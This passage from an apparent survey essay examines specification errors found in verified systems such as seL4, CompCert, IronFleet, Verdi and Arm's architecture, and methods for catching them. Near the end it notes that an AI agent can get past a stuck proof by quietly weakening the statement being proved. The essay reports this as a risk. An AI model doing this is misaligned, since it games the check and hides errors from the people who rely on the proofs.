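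The kernel can divide large caches, but not the small ones inside each processor core. The x86 and Arm processors tested had no instruction for resetting many of these smaller parts, so no kernel could close every timing channel on those processors. Sison's group worked with ETH Zürich on a processor that has the missing instructions, and is now building the new requirements into seL4's proofs. Once the proofs are finished, the confidentiality theorem will rest on an assumption that some hardware can satisfy, but it will still not cover timing on the many processors without these instructions.

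#### The manual and the specification

Programmers who use seL4 learn what it does from a reference manual written in English. Sison points out that nobody has proved that the formal specification agrees with the manual.

The gap became apparent when another team verified part of a small library for building systems on seL4. That proof needed facts about the kernel as Hoare triples, which state that if P holds before a command runs, Q holds afterwards. For example, a program calls *Recv* to collect a signal from another program. The caller needs to know that *Recv* delivers a signal if one is waiting, and that it changes nothing else the caller can see. The library's proof assumed such statements.

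If no signal is waiting, *Recv* is harder to describe. The kernel suspends the caller and may then handle any number of unrelated requests before another program sends the signal. The specification describes each entry into the kernel separately, so a statement about the whole call has to combine the first *Recv*, everything in between and the final signal. Sison found no earlier kernel project that had attempted this for calls that wait on another program, and reports that the proofs for a few such cases are nearly complete. He mentions no contradiction between the manual and the specification, but for some 17 years users of the best-known verified kernel had no proof that it does what its manual describes.

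#### The defect record

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found verified code that departs from the specification. People have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code, and have also found false assumptions about the hardware and the compiler.

The project itself reported the figure of zero. The figure is credible and suggests that the proof tools work, but it is not evidence that the specification is right. The project runs some tests to check whether the kernel's interface matches what its developers intended, and calls this testing the specification. It does not report how many mistakes these tests have caught.

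### The CompCert compiler

Combining verified parts does not necessarily produce a verified system. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, gives an example in a remark quoted by Monniaux and Boulmé. If seL4 were compiled with the verified compiler CompCert, the two proofs would use different logics, and nobody can be certain that the two projects make the same assumptions about what C programs mean. If they don't, both proofs can be correct without together guaranteeing that the compiled kernel behaves as specified.

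CompCert translates C into assembly language for several kinds of processor. Its theorem guarantees that the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source code if the program compiles successfully and never does anything the C standard leaves undefined, such as writing past the end of an array.

In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published a study in which they tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. If a program gives different results when compiled with two different compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. According to Fonseca and colleagues, Yang's team tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert.

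The location of the bugs is more informative than their number. Every other compiler had bugs in its middle stage, which rewrites programs to make them faster, but CompCert had none there. The tests did find bugs in CompCert's specification and its unproved parts. Yang's team wrote that, by early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they could not get to produce wrong code, despite spending about six years of processor time trying.

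Random testing finds a compiler mistake only if the mistake changes the output of some program, and a specification error may not affect any program until a developer changes the compiler. In 2022, Monniaux and Boulmé looked for mistakes in CompCert, including those that did not yet affect any program, by examining the compiler's design and the history of its code. They covered the official releases and two modified versions.

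Monniaux and Boulmé found no fault in the verified parts of the compiler. Most of the bugs were in the last step, where unproved code turns the compiler's internal list of instructions into text. In one modified version, this code printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. Another bug made the compiler produce wrong code, without any warning, for copying blocks of memory on four kinds of processor. Both were ordinary programming mistakes, but Monniaux and Boulmé also found errors in the specification.

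#### Registers wrongly declared untouched

The output of the proved part of CompCert includes pseudo-instructions, which are shorthand for operations such as "copy this block of memory". Unproved code later expands each one into several real instructions, which need registers (small storage slots inside the processor) for their intermediate values. The specification therefore lists the registers that each pseudo-instruction may overwrite, and the proof assumes that every other register keeps its value.

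On three kinds of processor, some pseudo-instructions overwrote the register that holds the return address, but the specification did not list that register as overwritten. The return address is where the program should continue once the current function has finished. This omission could cause a failure.

1. A program calls a function, and the processor stores the return address, say 4000, in the register.
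2. The function calls no other functions, so to save time the compiler leaves out the instructions that would keep a spare copy of the address.
3. A pseudo-instruction in the function uses the register for an intermediate value, say 17.
4. The function ends, and the processor continues at address 17 instead of 4000.

According to the specification, the register still holds 4000 after step 3, so a proof that the shortcut in step 2 is safe would succeed.

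No user seems to have received faulty code because of this. CompCert took the shortcut only on PowerPC processors, and the incomplete lists were for other processors. But a developer could have added the same shortcut for two of the affected processors, and the proofs would still have succeeded. The developers fixed the problem by correcting the lists rather than the code, so it was a specification error even by the strict test of what a competent team would change.

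#### A speculative load modelled as returning zero

The other error was in a version of CompCert for the KVX, a processor made by Kalray. A load copies a value from memory into a register. On most processors, an ordinary load from an invalid address stops the program. The KVX also has a speculative load, which instead returns 0 and lets the program continue.

In the compiler's higher-level languages, a speculative load from an invalid address returns "undefined", a placeholder that any actual value may replace. The assembly language specification gave the result as 0, as in the processor's documentation. Since 0 can replace "undefined", the refinement proof succeeded.

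However, CompCert and the processor defined "invalid" differently. In CompCert, an address is invalid if it lies outside the blocks of memory that the program has set aside. The processor checks only whether the address lies in a page, a much larger unit, that the program may use. Suppose an array takes up the first 16 bytes of a 4,096-byte page, and the program does a speculative load from just past the end of the array. Under CompCert's specification, the address is invalid and the load returns 0, but the processor returns whatever is stored there, which may not be 0. A developer could have added an optimisation that relied on the 0 and proved it correct under the specification, but the compiled program would have gone wrong.

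The developers changed the result in the assembly specification from 0 to "undefined". Proofs can no longer rely on a particular value, which is correct because the value could be anything. The original author had copied the documentation accurately but applied its statement about invalid addresses to addresses that the processor treats as valid.

Monniaux and Boulmé also question CompCert's assumption that a program's requests for memory always succeed. In theory, an optimisation proved correct under this assumption could delete a programmer's check for running out of memory, though they know of none that does.

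The two researchers helped to develop the KVX version, so they know the code well but are not outsiders. Many of the errors they describe had already been found and fixed, and nobody knows how many remain. Academic research pays much attention to the logical axioms behind the compiler and to the tool that turns proved definitions into a running program, but neither had caused any of the bugs they found. Most of the errors were in more mundane parts, such as the description of the processor.

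### Three verified distributed systems

In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which were research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each is a distributed system that keeps copies of the same data on several networked servers. The servers follow a set of rules, called a protocol, to keep the copies consistent.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers read the code and specifications and ran the servers under difficult conditions, such as duplicated network packets and simulated disk errors. None of the bugs were in the protocols, although the researchers looked specifically for protocol mistakes and spent more than eight months on the search.

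| System | Interface code | Specification | Tools | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive because such protocols are hard to program. For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four widely used unverified systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, and every system had at least one. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

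#### Interface code and missing guarantees

Most of the bugs arose because the proved code relied on properties of its surroundings that the interface code did not provide. One bug broke causal consistency, Chapar's central guarantee that no client sees an effect without its cause. For example, client A stores the value "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers A's first message again, and the server reapplies it. Client C reads "Reply" under the second key but "NA" under the first.

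Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. The developers replied that the guarantee holds whenever communication has the properties their model assumes. They suggested some repairs to the code, such as replacing UDP, and one to the model. Fonseca and colleagues count the bug as a fault in interface code, but one could also call it a false environment assumption.

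Nine of the eleven interface bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi's and Chapar's proofs cover only safety properties, which say that a system never does certain wrong things. A stopped server does nothing, so it doesn't violate them. Buyers of replicated systems mostly want them to keep running, but the developers never claimed to have proved that they would.

One of the crashes happened in code that Verdi's developers generated from a verified function. The function lists the updates a server missed while offline and calls itself once for each. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function ran out of the memory reserved for such calls and crashed the leading server. The function met its specification, which did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues list this crash under interface code, but on the broad count it looks more like a specification error, because the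 proof depended on unlimited memory.

The tool bugs had little to do with logic. IronFleet's download package contained incompatible files, so the program that searches for proofs crashed on startup. The script that controlled the process read the first message, which listed no errors, and ignored the next, which reported the crash. It could therefore accept any program as verified, including one that asserted something false.

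#### The IronFleet specification

The most disputed of the 16 bugs concerns the guarantees IronFleet gives applications. Suppose a client asks a counter to add 1, and the reply gets lost. The client cannot tell whether the server received the request, so it sends it again. If the server carries out both requests, the counter goes up by 2. Application developers therefore usually expect "exactly-once" behaviour, in which the server recognises the repeated request and does not carry it out again.

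IronFleet's server correctly recognised repeated requests by tracking a number that each client attached to its requests, but the specification did not require it to do so. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that the server no longer recognised repeated requests, and it still passed verification. They also proved from the specification that a counter could reach any value after a single request.

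IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification did not guarantee exactly-once behaviour, but said they had known this and denied that it was a bug. Their stated goal was linearizability, which roughly means that each operation appears to happen at one moment between the request and the reply. As they understood the term, it did not include exactly-once behaviour, and an application could filter out repeated requests itself. They added a comment to the code explaining the limit.

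Fonseca and colleagues still call it a bug, because applications generally expect this guarantee from such a library. They admit the omission was not obvious to them at first, even though they were studying the specification closely.

Both sides agree on the technical facts and disagree only about whether a specification should be judged by what its developers intended or by what its users reasonably expect. The property matched the developers' intentions, so by that standard there was no error, but it was weaker than users would reasonably expect. Users' expectations matter more for residual risk, because a programmer who relies on the word "linearizability" will get wrong results if a later version of the server drops the check. The developers' position would have been stronger if the explanatory comment had been there from the start.

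The bug did no harm in the version that Fonseca and colleagues studied, because the server did better than its specification required. They describe this as a form of redundancy. A proved component can violate its required property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching fault in the specification or the tools hides it.

Chapar's specification error was simpler. Its developers also verified small example programs, one of which uploaded a photo and then a post announcing it. The check was meant to confirm that anyone who could see the post could also see the photo. But after finding the post, the program checked for the post again instead of the photo, so the check always passed. The developers fixed the error by replacing the word "post" with "photo" in the second check.

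### Amazon's C library

The three distributed systems came from research groups, whereas Amazon uses its C library in its own products and repeats the verification every time a programmer changes the code. The library's specifications contained more errors than Priya and colleagues list.

After Priya and colleagues reported the mistake in the definition of a valid byte buffer, Amazon's engineers reviewed this library and related ones and found many similar problems. An error in a shared definition can affect many checks, and 29 of the 169 checks concern byte buffers. Priya and colleagues say they do not know how many errors remain.

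Amazon's engineers had taken care to review the specifications and use coverage reports. But a line can go unexecuted for a harmless reason, so these reports don't clearly show whether something is wrong, and people can get used to ignoring them.

### A safety system at a particle accelerator

Requirements played a larger part in verifying a system that keeps people away from radiation at GSI, a German research centre for heavy-ion physics. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how GSI engaged specialists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to verify the program that controls access to the areas near the beam. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues believe this was the first time one organisation had handed a complete safety-critical program of this type to another for formal verification.

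Engineers at GSI wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and a separate CERN team checked the program against the requirements. The engineers used formats they could read themselves, such as tables showing which combinations of inputs should switch on each output. Whenever the checkers found a mismatch, they first told the engineers, who then looked for the cause with the programmers. This could lead to changes in the program, the requirements or both. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that the process made the requirements less ambiguous and that the final program matches them.

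The program also used closed-source functions from Siemens, including one that raises an error if two signals stay in the wrong combination for too long. To verify the program, the verification team had to write their own version of this function. They read the documentation, ran the original in a simulator, recorded how its outputs changed over time and then proved that their version behaved the same way in every scenario they had simulated. They had to assume that the two versions also match in all other scenarios. The verification of this radiation-protection system therefore depends partly on how well the simulated scenarios were chosen.

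### Comparing the counts

Combining these cases into an error rate would make little sense because Klein and colleagues counted corrections made before their proof was complete, while Fonseca and colleagues counted faults in finished prototypes. The researchers also don't agree on what counts as one error. A wrong definition that dozens of checks use may be listed as a single defect.

The share of specification errors also depends heavily on where people look. Fonseca and colleagues found that 2 of 16 bugs were specification errors, but much of their work was stress-testing the servers, and a weak specification does not make a server misbehave. They say that three systems and 16 bugs are a small basis for generalising. Priya and colleagues spent much of their year checking the specifications, and 6 of the 7 defects they found were errors in specifications or assumptions. Neither fraction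 is a good estimate for verified software in general.

The claim that proofs remove implementation errors has much better support. Yang's team tested CompCert with random programs, Monniaux and Boulmé examined its design, and Fonseca and colleagues spent months looking for protocol bugs. None of them found proved code that violated its specification. The closest case is the Verdi function that ran out of memory.

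The specification errors also did little harm. In IronFleet, Chapar and CompCert, nobody has reported a wrong result caused by the errors in the required properties or processor descriptions, because the programs happened to be right anyway. This is reassuring about competent programmers working on familiar problems, but it is weaker evidence about specifications in general, as the attacks on Needham–Schroeder and WPA2 show.

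These specifications were also unusually easy to check. Monniaux and Boulmé could compare CompCert with processor manuals and the C standard, and Fonseca and colleagues knew from the literature what a replicated server normally guarantees. If a specification is the only precise description of what people want, researchers have much less to compare it with, and few known errors may only mean that nobody had a good way to look for them.

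## How specification errors are found

People can't check a specification directly against what they intended, because they have no precise record of the intention. Available methods instead compare the specification with something people do have, such as test results, a working program, facts they are sure of or a plain English description. A method fails where the thing it compares against is missing, so its requirements matter as much as the errors it has found.

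### Running the specification on known cases

People can test an executable specification on cases where they already know the right answer. Arm, which designs processors, has done this on a large scale with its architecture specification, which describes what every instruction does and how the processor protects memory. Anyone who verifies a compiler or a kernel for an Arm processor depends on such a description.

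*Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to make ARM's architecture specification executable. The documents for the two processor families ran to more than 6,000 pages and contained over 50,000 lines of pseudocode written for human readers.

Preparing the pseudocode already exposed gaps. Reid's team changed about 12 per cent of the lines to fix syntax and type errors, few of which would have confused a human reader. Other parts of the specification existed only in English. Even the basic cycle of fetching an instruction, executing it and moving on to the next was described only in English passages scattered across the manual. In some places there was a short comment instead of code, and writing the missing code often revealed cases that the comment had not covered.

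The team then ran the test programs that Arm uses on its real processors, each of which prints "PASSED" or "FAILED". For the 64-bit processors alone, there were over 11,000 programs, which executed 2.5 billion instructions in total. One failure led to a disagreement inside Arm's own material:

1. The pseudocode and the English text in the manual described different behaviour.
2. The test originally followed the pseudocode, while Arm's simulator followed the English.
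3. Somebody had noticed that the test and the simulator disagreed, and had changed the test to match the simulator.
4. The architects, when the team asked them, said that the pseudocode was right. Arm then corrected the English, the test and the simulator.

By the third step, three of the four sources agreed and all three were wrong, so following the majority would have introduced an error into a correct specification. Comparisons like this are strong evidence only if the sources are independent, and here someone had copied the answer from one source to another. The architects could settle the question because they knew what they had meant.

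For cases without a prepared answer, the team generated random sequences of instructions, ran them on both the specification and the simulator, and compared the results step by step. This exposed an error in the specification of an instruction that reports who may access a memory location. The instruction involves a switch between secure and non-secure mode, and the specification's notation hid which of two copies of a register the instruction was reading.

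Running the specification also revealed possible attacks that the architects had not considered. When an interrupt arrives, the microcontroller saves the interrupted program's integer registers and sets them to zero. To save time, it leaves the floating-point registers alone unless the interrupt code uses them. To check whether this shortcut could leak secret data, Reid's team ran every combination of starting mode, ending mode and register use, and traced where each piece of data went. Tests of this kind found places where the specification departed from the architects' intentions, as well as attacks that those intentions had failed to cover.

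Reid gives examples of the errors from this work but doesn't say how many there were in total. Some parts of the specification are also hard to test because they allow the processor to do almost anything for certain instructions, so no result counts as a failure. The team had misunderstood a rule about these instructions, and found out only when they used a model checker to compare the specification with a processor design.

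A specification that several groups use gets checked more. In the slides for the talk *How can you trust formally verified software?*, Reid (2017) advised testing the specifications you depend on, making sure they have several uses, and writing a specification of the specification.

Amazon's C library illustrates the second piece of advice. Its checks were written in C but broke the language's rules by reading uninitialized variables. The original model checker treated such variables as holding any possible value, but the read has no defined meaning to an ordinary C compiler. Priya and colleagues fixed this and moved all 169 checks to a second model checker, 153 to a tool that explores a program's paths with symbols in place of values, and 146 to a random tester. Sanity checks in the second model checker, combined with the team's own model of memory allocation, exposed the mistake in the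 definition of a valid byte buffer.

### Testing the assumptions separately

People can also test the code around a verified program to see whether the proof's assumptions about its environment hold. Fonseca and colleagues wrote three small programs that connect directly to the interface code of Verdi, a verified distributed system, and leave out the proved part. Two check that messages arrive unaltered, one between servers and the other between clients and servers. The third checks that the record of past operations survives a crash.

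They combined these programs with a tool that creates the worst conditions the operating system allows. It reorders and duplicates network packets, interrupts disk writes halfway and reports false errors. The tests detected every interface bug in the study except one, in which a verified function ran out of memory. Their full test kit, which also covers specifications and proof tools, detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

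These figures somewhat overstate how well the kit works, since Fonseca and colleagues built it after finding the bugs. The approach is still efficient, because testers can ignore the proved code and focus on a few hundred lines around it. But the kit imitates only the kinds of bad behaviour that somebody programmed into it. It would not have helped with the Needham–Schroeder protocol, where the false assumption was that all users are honest.

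### Proving expected consequences

Tests cover only the cases that people try. Another weakness, which Reid notes in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, is that executable specifications describe what happens but are poor at expressing what must never happen. A new feature could break a basic security rule and still pass every existing test.

His solution was to prove that the specification of v8-M, Arm's design for microcontrollers, satisfies general rules taken from English sentences in the manual. The pseudocode describes one instruction at a time, whereas these sentences make claims about the processor as a whole, so an error in one is less likely to reappear in the other. Processor designers can also review a short list of rules without being experts in verification.

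There were 38 invariants, which must hold at all times, and 23 other properties, which must hold after every step. Let I stand for all the invariants together, P for the properties and s₀ for the state of the processor just after it powers up. Reid had to show two things:

*I(s₀) is true, and*

*if I(s) is true and the processor can step from s to s′, then I(s′) and P(s′) are true.*

By induction, the invariants then hold in every state that the processor can reach, however long it runs.

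Reid used a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To prove a rule, he had the solver search for a case in which the rule fails. If the solver establishes that there is no such case, the rule is proved, and if it finds one, the case shows where to look for the mistake. The solver accepts only simple formulas, so Reid's software first removed every loop and function call from the specification, which expanded it from 15,000 lines to about 500,000, or about 750,000 with the processor's security features switched on.

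| | Security features off | Security features on |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants proved | 36 of 38 | 33 of 38 |
| Properties proved | 21 of 23 | 19 of 23 |
| Rules that failed | 1 property | 2 properties |
| No answer in the time allowed | 2 invariants, 1 property | 5 invariants, 2 properties |

A failure does not show whether the specification or the rule is wrong, and Reid had not yet determined which was at fault for the failures in the table. The unanswered invariants are a more serious problem because each proof about a step assumes that all 38 invariants held before that step. If one of them is false, the other proofs may be worthless. Reid therefore treated the method as a way to find errors and did not claim a guarantee.

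*Who guards the guards?* (Reid 2017) reports twelve errors found by checking Arm's specification against a set of rules. Two of the errors affected security, and Arm fixed all twelve. Arm had already tested the specification extensively without finding them. Reid had written down only a fraction of the rules he thought should hold.

Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's server specification with the specification of a small counter application and proved that the counter could reach any value after a single request. A proof that a specification permits something absurd is conclusive. Failing to prove that it guarantees something desirable is weaker evidence of an error, because a proof may exist that nobody has found. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who did not write the specification write tests of it, since the original developers are likely to repeat their own misunderstandings.

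#### Definitions that nobody can run

Mathematicians have the same problem with definitions that no computer can execute. In December 2020, Peter Scholze asked for a machine check of a difficult theorem he and Dustin Clausen had proved. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project led by Johan Commelin, finished the check in July 2022 using the proof assistant Lean. The theorem's statement depends on a long chain of definitions of infinite objects. If one of those definitions had been subtly wrong, Lean would have accepted a proof of a different theorem.

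The team could not run the definitions on test inputs, so they supplied short machine-checked examples showing that the defined objects have the properties mathematicians expect. A reader who knows the subject can look at these examples and gain confidence in the definitions without working through every line behind them.

Proving that a definition has the expected properties can establish that it is right, as it does for the real numbers. One can define them through infinite sequences of fractions, and no program can decide in general whether two such sequences define the same number. But one can prove that the defined objects can be added, multiplied, divided and ordered according to the usual rules, and that every non-empty set of them with an upper bound has a least upper bound. A classical theorem states that any two systems with these properties are the same except for the names of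 their elements, so proving the properties shows that the definition is right, however complicated it is.

Few concepts have a theorem like this. Without one, each proved consequence excludes some wrong definitions and leaves others. In the sorting example, "the output is ordered" and "the output has the same length as the input" are both consequences of sorting, but a program that returned a list of zeros of the right length would satisfy them. Proving many consequences is less important than proving ones that exclude the mistakes people are likely to make.

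The method also requires expectations that people trust more than the definition. Mathematicians have used the real numbers for well over a century and agree about how they behave. seL4's developers had similarly firm expectations when they proved their security theorems, because nobody disputes that one program should not overwrite another's memory without permission. If people disagree about a definition's consequences, or have never thought about them, they have few properties to prove as a check on it.

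### Damaging the program on purpose

Deliberately breaking a verified program and repeating the proof can show whether its specification is too weak. If the proof still succeeds, the specification did not require whatever the change removed.

Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically. A developer chooses a function and a maximum number of changes, and the tool makes random changes of three kinds: it alters part of a condition, prevents an update to a data structure or removes a whole statement. They tried it on three functions in IronFleet to see how many attempts it would take to disable the recognition of repeated requests without causing the proof to fail. The averages were 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts.

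The numbers are high partly because IronFleet's proof requires two layers, a description of the protocol and the program itself, to agree. A change to one layer makes the proof fail unless the tool happens to make the matching change to the other. Fonseca and colleagues already knew about the gap when they chose the functions. Someone who did not know where to look would need more attempts, each requiring another run of the verifier.

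Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, applied the idea more widely, using programs in Dafny, a language where the programmer writes the specification next to the code and a verifier looks for the proof automatically. Their tool makes 40 kinds of small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" or deleting a statement. They took many from testing tools for other languages and derived others from 1,475 corrections to real Dafny projects.

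In one example, a program returns the items that two arrays have in common. The specification requires every item in the result to occur in both arrays, but doesn't require every shared item to be in the result. If a tool deletes the block of code that adds items, the program always returns an empty list and still passes verification. The repair is to change "if" to "if and only if" in one line of the specification and give the verifier an extra hint.

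Amaral and colleagues produced 118,458 pairs of original and changed versions from 794 programs. They examined 284 of the changes that survived verification and found five weak specifications, or about one for every 241 lines of code. That is fairly few for so much manual work, although several surviving changes can reveal the same weak specification. Many changes survive because they don't affect what the program does. For example, a loop that stops when a counter equals ten usually behaves the same if it stops when the counter is at least ten. No algorithm can recognise all such cases, so someone has to check by hand.

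IronSpec, an earlier tool that Amaral and colleagues describe, makes the specification stricter and checks whether the unchanged program still passes. If it passes, the program does more than the original specification required, and a developer can decide whether the stricter version was the intended one. IronSpec found two faults in 14 Dafny methods this way.

All these tools look for differences between what the program does and what the specification requires, so they miss anything that both omit. For example, a vulnerable Wi-Fi device already reset its packet numbers without any deliberately introduced faults, and repeating the proof with such faults added would not have drawn attention to the missing property.

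#### Automatic checks for vacuity

Vacuous checks are easier to find because a tool can look for them without information about what people intended. The tool that Priya and colleagues used gives a warning for each check in the specification that no run can reach. This exposed the error in the priority queue that no one had noticed from the coverage reports.

Priya and colleagues faced mostly practical difficulties. Compilers sometimes duplicate code, and one copy may be unreachable for harmless reasons, so the team made the tool report a problem only if all the copies were unreachable. Compilers also delete code that can never run, which can include the faulty check itself. The tool can list everything the compiler deleted, but most of the list has nothing to do with specifications, and the team had not solved this problem.

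A check can also be reachable and still verify nothing new. The faulty check on Chapar's photo program ran every time, but it only repeated a condition already known to be true. The test kit that Fonseca and colleagues built did not detect this error.

### Reading the specification

Reading the specification is the oldest way to find errors in it, and the one most projects rely on. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's complaint that nobody reads proofs about programs matters less now that machines check the proofs, but it still applies to specifications. A proof checker can't check whether a formula matches the informal idea behind it, so readers have to judge that.

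Specifications are often shorter than programs, but few experiments have tested whether people understand them. Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory studied temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. They tested whether people could use such statements to judge if a system would avoid bad outcomes and reach good ones. Some participants were experts in formal methods, and others had no training in them before the experiment.

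*STL* (Siu et al., 2023) concludes that temporal-logic specifications are not inherently interpretable by humans. The experts overestimated how interpretable the specifications are. The paper adds that most of the literature claims interpretability without citing any experiments on people. It leaves open whether better design could make formal specifications easier to understand.

Even a very short formula can cause trouble. Let G mean "at every moment from now on" and F mean "at some moment from now on". Consider two statements about a warning light:

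*G F on, and F G on.*

The formula "always eventually on" means that at every moment there is a later moment at which the light is on, so a light that flashes forever satisfies it. "Eventually always on" means that the light eventually stays on permanently, which rules out a flashing light. The formulas differ only in the order of their symbols, and a reader who mistook one for the other could approve a specification that allows the light to go out repeatedly.

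The experiment covered only one family of notations, so its result may not apply to every specification. The engineers at GSI, for instance, could read their own tables of inputs and outputs. But the experts' overconfidence is a problem for any review, since a reader who wrongly feels sure has no reason to look again. Even careful readers can miss errors, as Fonseca and colleagues at first missed the gap in IronFleet's specification.

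### Translating the specification back into plain language

People who cannot read a formal specification may be able to read an English translation. Language models can now produce such translations quickly, and another model can compare each translation with the original requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) builds and measures a tool that does both.

The tool gives one model only the specification and has it describe in English what the specification guarantees. A second model then decides whether that description and the original requirement express the same guarantee. The tool withholds the requirement from the first model, which might otherwise describe what the specification was supposed to mean instead of what it does mean.

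In one test, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array. The specification defined the result as the items from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. It therefore gives [5, 6] for [5, 6, 7], when the result should be [6, 7]. The first model correctly described the specified result as all elements except the last. The second model disputed the specification because the requirement was to remove the first element.

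Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a specification. The Dafny pairs came from 62 textbook programs, and the pairs for the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq came from a university mathematics competition. The researchers or the makers of earlier collections had introduced the errors on purpose. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs passed the verifier. In about a third of all the pairs, the researchers had rewritten the specification without changing its meaning, so that a model could not score well merely by detecting edits.

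The table gives the average of two percentages: the share of faithful specifications that the model accepted and the share of faulty ones that it disputed. A model that accepted everything would score 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
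| Two steps, as in claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The two-step method had the best average in every language, but most of the improvement came from raising fewer false alarms. On Dafny it missed about 6 per cent of the faulty specifications and wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of the faithful ones. On Lean the figures were about 12 and 13 per cent. A single model with the list of hints missed only about 4 per cent of the faulty Lean specifications, though it raised many more false alarms. Anyone concerned mainly with residual risk might therefore prefer the simpler method for Lean, because false alarms take time to check but don't leave errors in the system.

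Suppose a project has 1,000 Lean specifications and 100 of them are faulty. At the measured rates, claimcheck would dispute about 88 of the faulty ones and about 113 of the 900 faithful ones. If reviewers read only the disputed specifications, they would read about 200 instead of 1,000 but miss about 12 faulty ones.

Hiding the requirement from the translating model helped. When Amster and colleagues let that model see the requirement, the tool disputed 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty specifications. But the two-step design matters less with stronger models, and the strongest judge they tried scored between 91.4 and 94.8 in a single step. They also cite an earlier comparison in which translating back did clearly worse than asking a model directly. That comparison used Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled.

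Scores would probably be lower in practice. A planted error usually changes one identifiable thing, whereas a real one can come from a misunderstanding that affects the whole text. In the Isabelle and Rocq tests, most of the faulty statements were negations of the correct one, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defect to catch. They also tested only specifications short enough to read in one pass, and they name this as the main thing to change before making a stronger claim.

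The comparison also treats the English requirement as correct. If the requirement omits something people want, a faithful specification omits it too, and the tool confirms that the two agree.

### What each method needs

Some specifications cannot be run on examples because they describe objects that no computer can calculate, and some are too long for anyone to read in full. A specification can have both problems. A language model might get through more text than a person, but no one has yet measured how well it would translate a very long specification.

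People can still prove expected consequences of a definition, because proving a property requires understanding only the parts of the definition that bear on it. The proofs may be hard. Reid's solver could not settle every rule about a specification of 15,000 lines, and people had to construct the proofs themselves for definitions like those in the Liquid Tensor Experiment. People can also check for vacuity and contradiction, for example by proving that at least one case satisfies all the assumptions, but a specification can pass these checks and still describe the wrong thing. Damaging the program is possible only after somebody has built and verified it.

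| Method | Must the specification run? | Must someone read all of it? | What else it needs | Usable without running it or reading all of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running it on known cases | Yes | No | Right answers from an independent source | No |
| Testing the environment assumptions | No | No, only the assumptions | Surroundings that people can run and disturb | Yes, but only for those assumptions |
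| Proving expected consequences | No | No | Consequences that people are sure of, and the ability to prove them | Yes |
| Checking for vacuity or contradiction | No | No | A tool or a person able to find a case that meets the conditions | Yes, but it finds only these errors |
| Damaging the program | No | No | A verified program, a repeatable proof and someone to judge the surviving changes | Only once a verified program exists |
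| Reading it | No | Yes | Readers who understand the notation and know what people want | No |
| Translating it back into plain language | No | Yes, a language model | A correct requirement in plain language | Not shown for long specifications |

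## When AI systems write the specifications and the proofs

For most of the history of verification, writing the proof took far more work than writing the specification. The two refinement proofs for seL4 took 11 person-years. AI coding agents, which are language models that write files, run tools and react to the results, can now do some proof work in hours.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes a collection of security software that agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a form of the Ada programming language designed for proof. One person supervised the agents and wrote no proofs, and no code except for one data structure. The collection has about 77,700 lines of code, and the prover established all 49,280 proof obligations, the separate statements that had to be proved. One component took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks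 to write and prove a comparable version. Philipp estimates that the method reduces supervision effort by a factor of 20 to 40, but calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on a single case.

When proofs take this little effort, most of the remaining human work is deciding what to prove. Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that checking specifications is now the main bottleneck, because "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". An oracle is anything that can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every number that occurs twice. A model can write a specification for either reading and prove a program correct against it, but only the person who asked knows which one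 they meant.

Automating proofs may also remove one way people have found specification errors. The seL4 team made roughly 250 corrections to its specifications because proofs got stuck and people had to work out why. An AI agent can get past a stuck proof by weakening the statement it is trying to prove, without anyone learning that something was wrong.

One response is to ask the user short questions about what the code should do. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user about those inputs. For a request to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers "no", the result should not repeat elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code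 from 40 to 84 per cent. The tasks were short benchmark problems, so the study provides little evidence about large specifications.

### Two faults that the proofs missed

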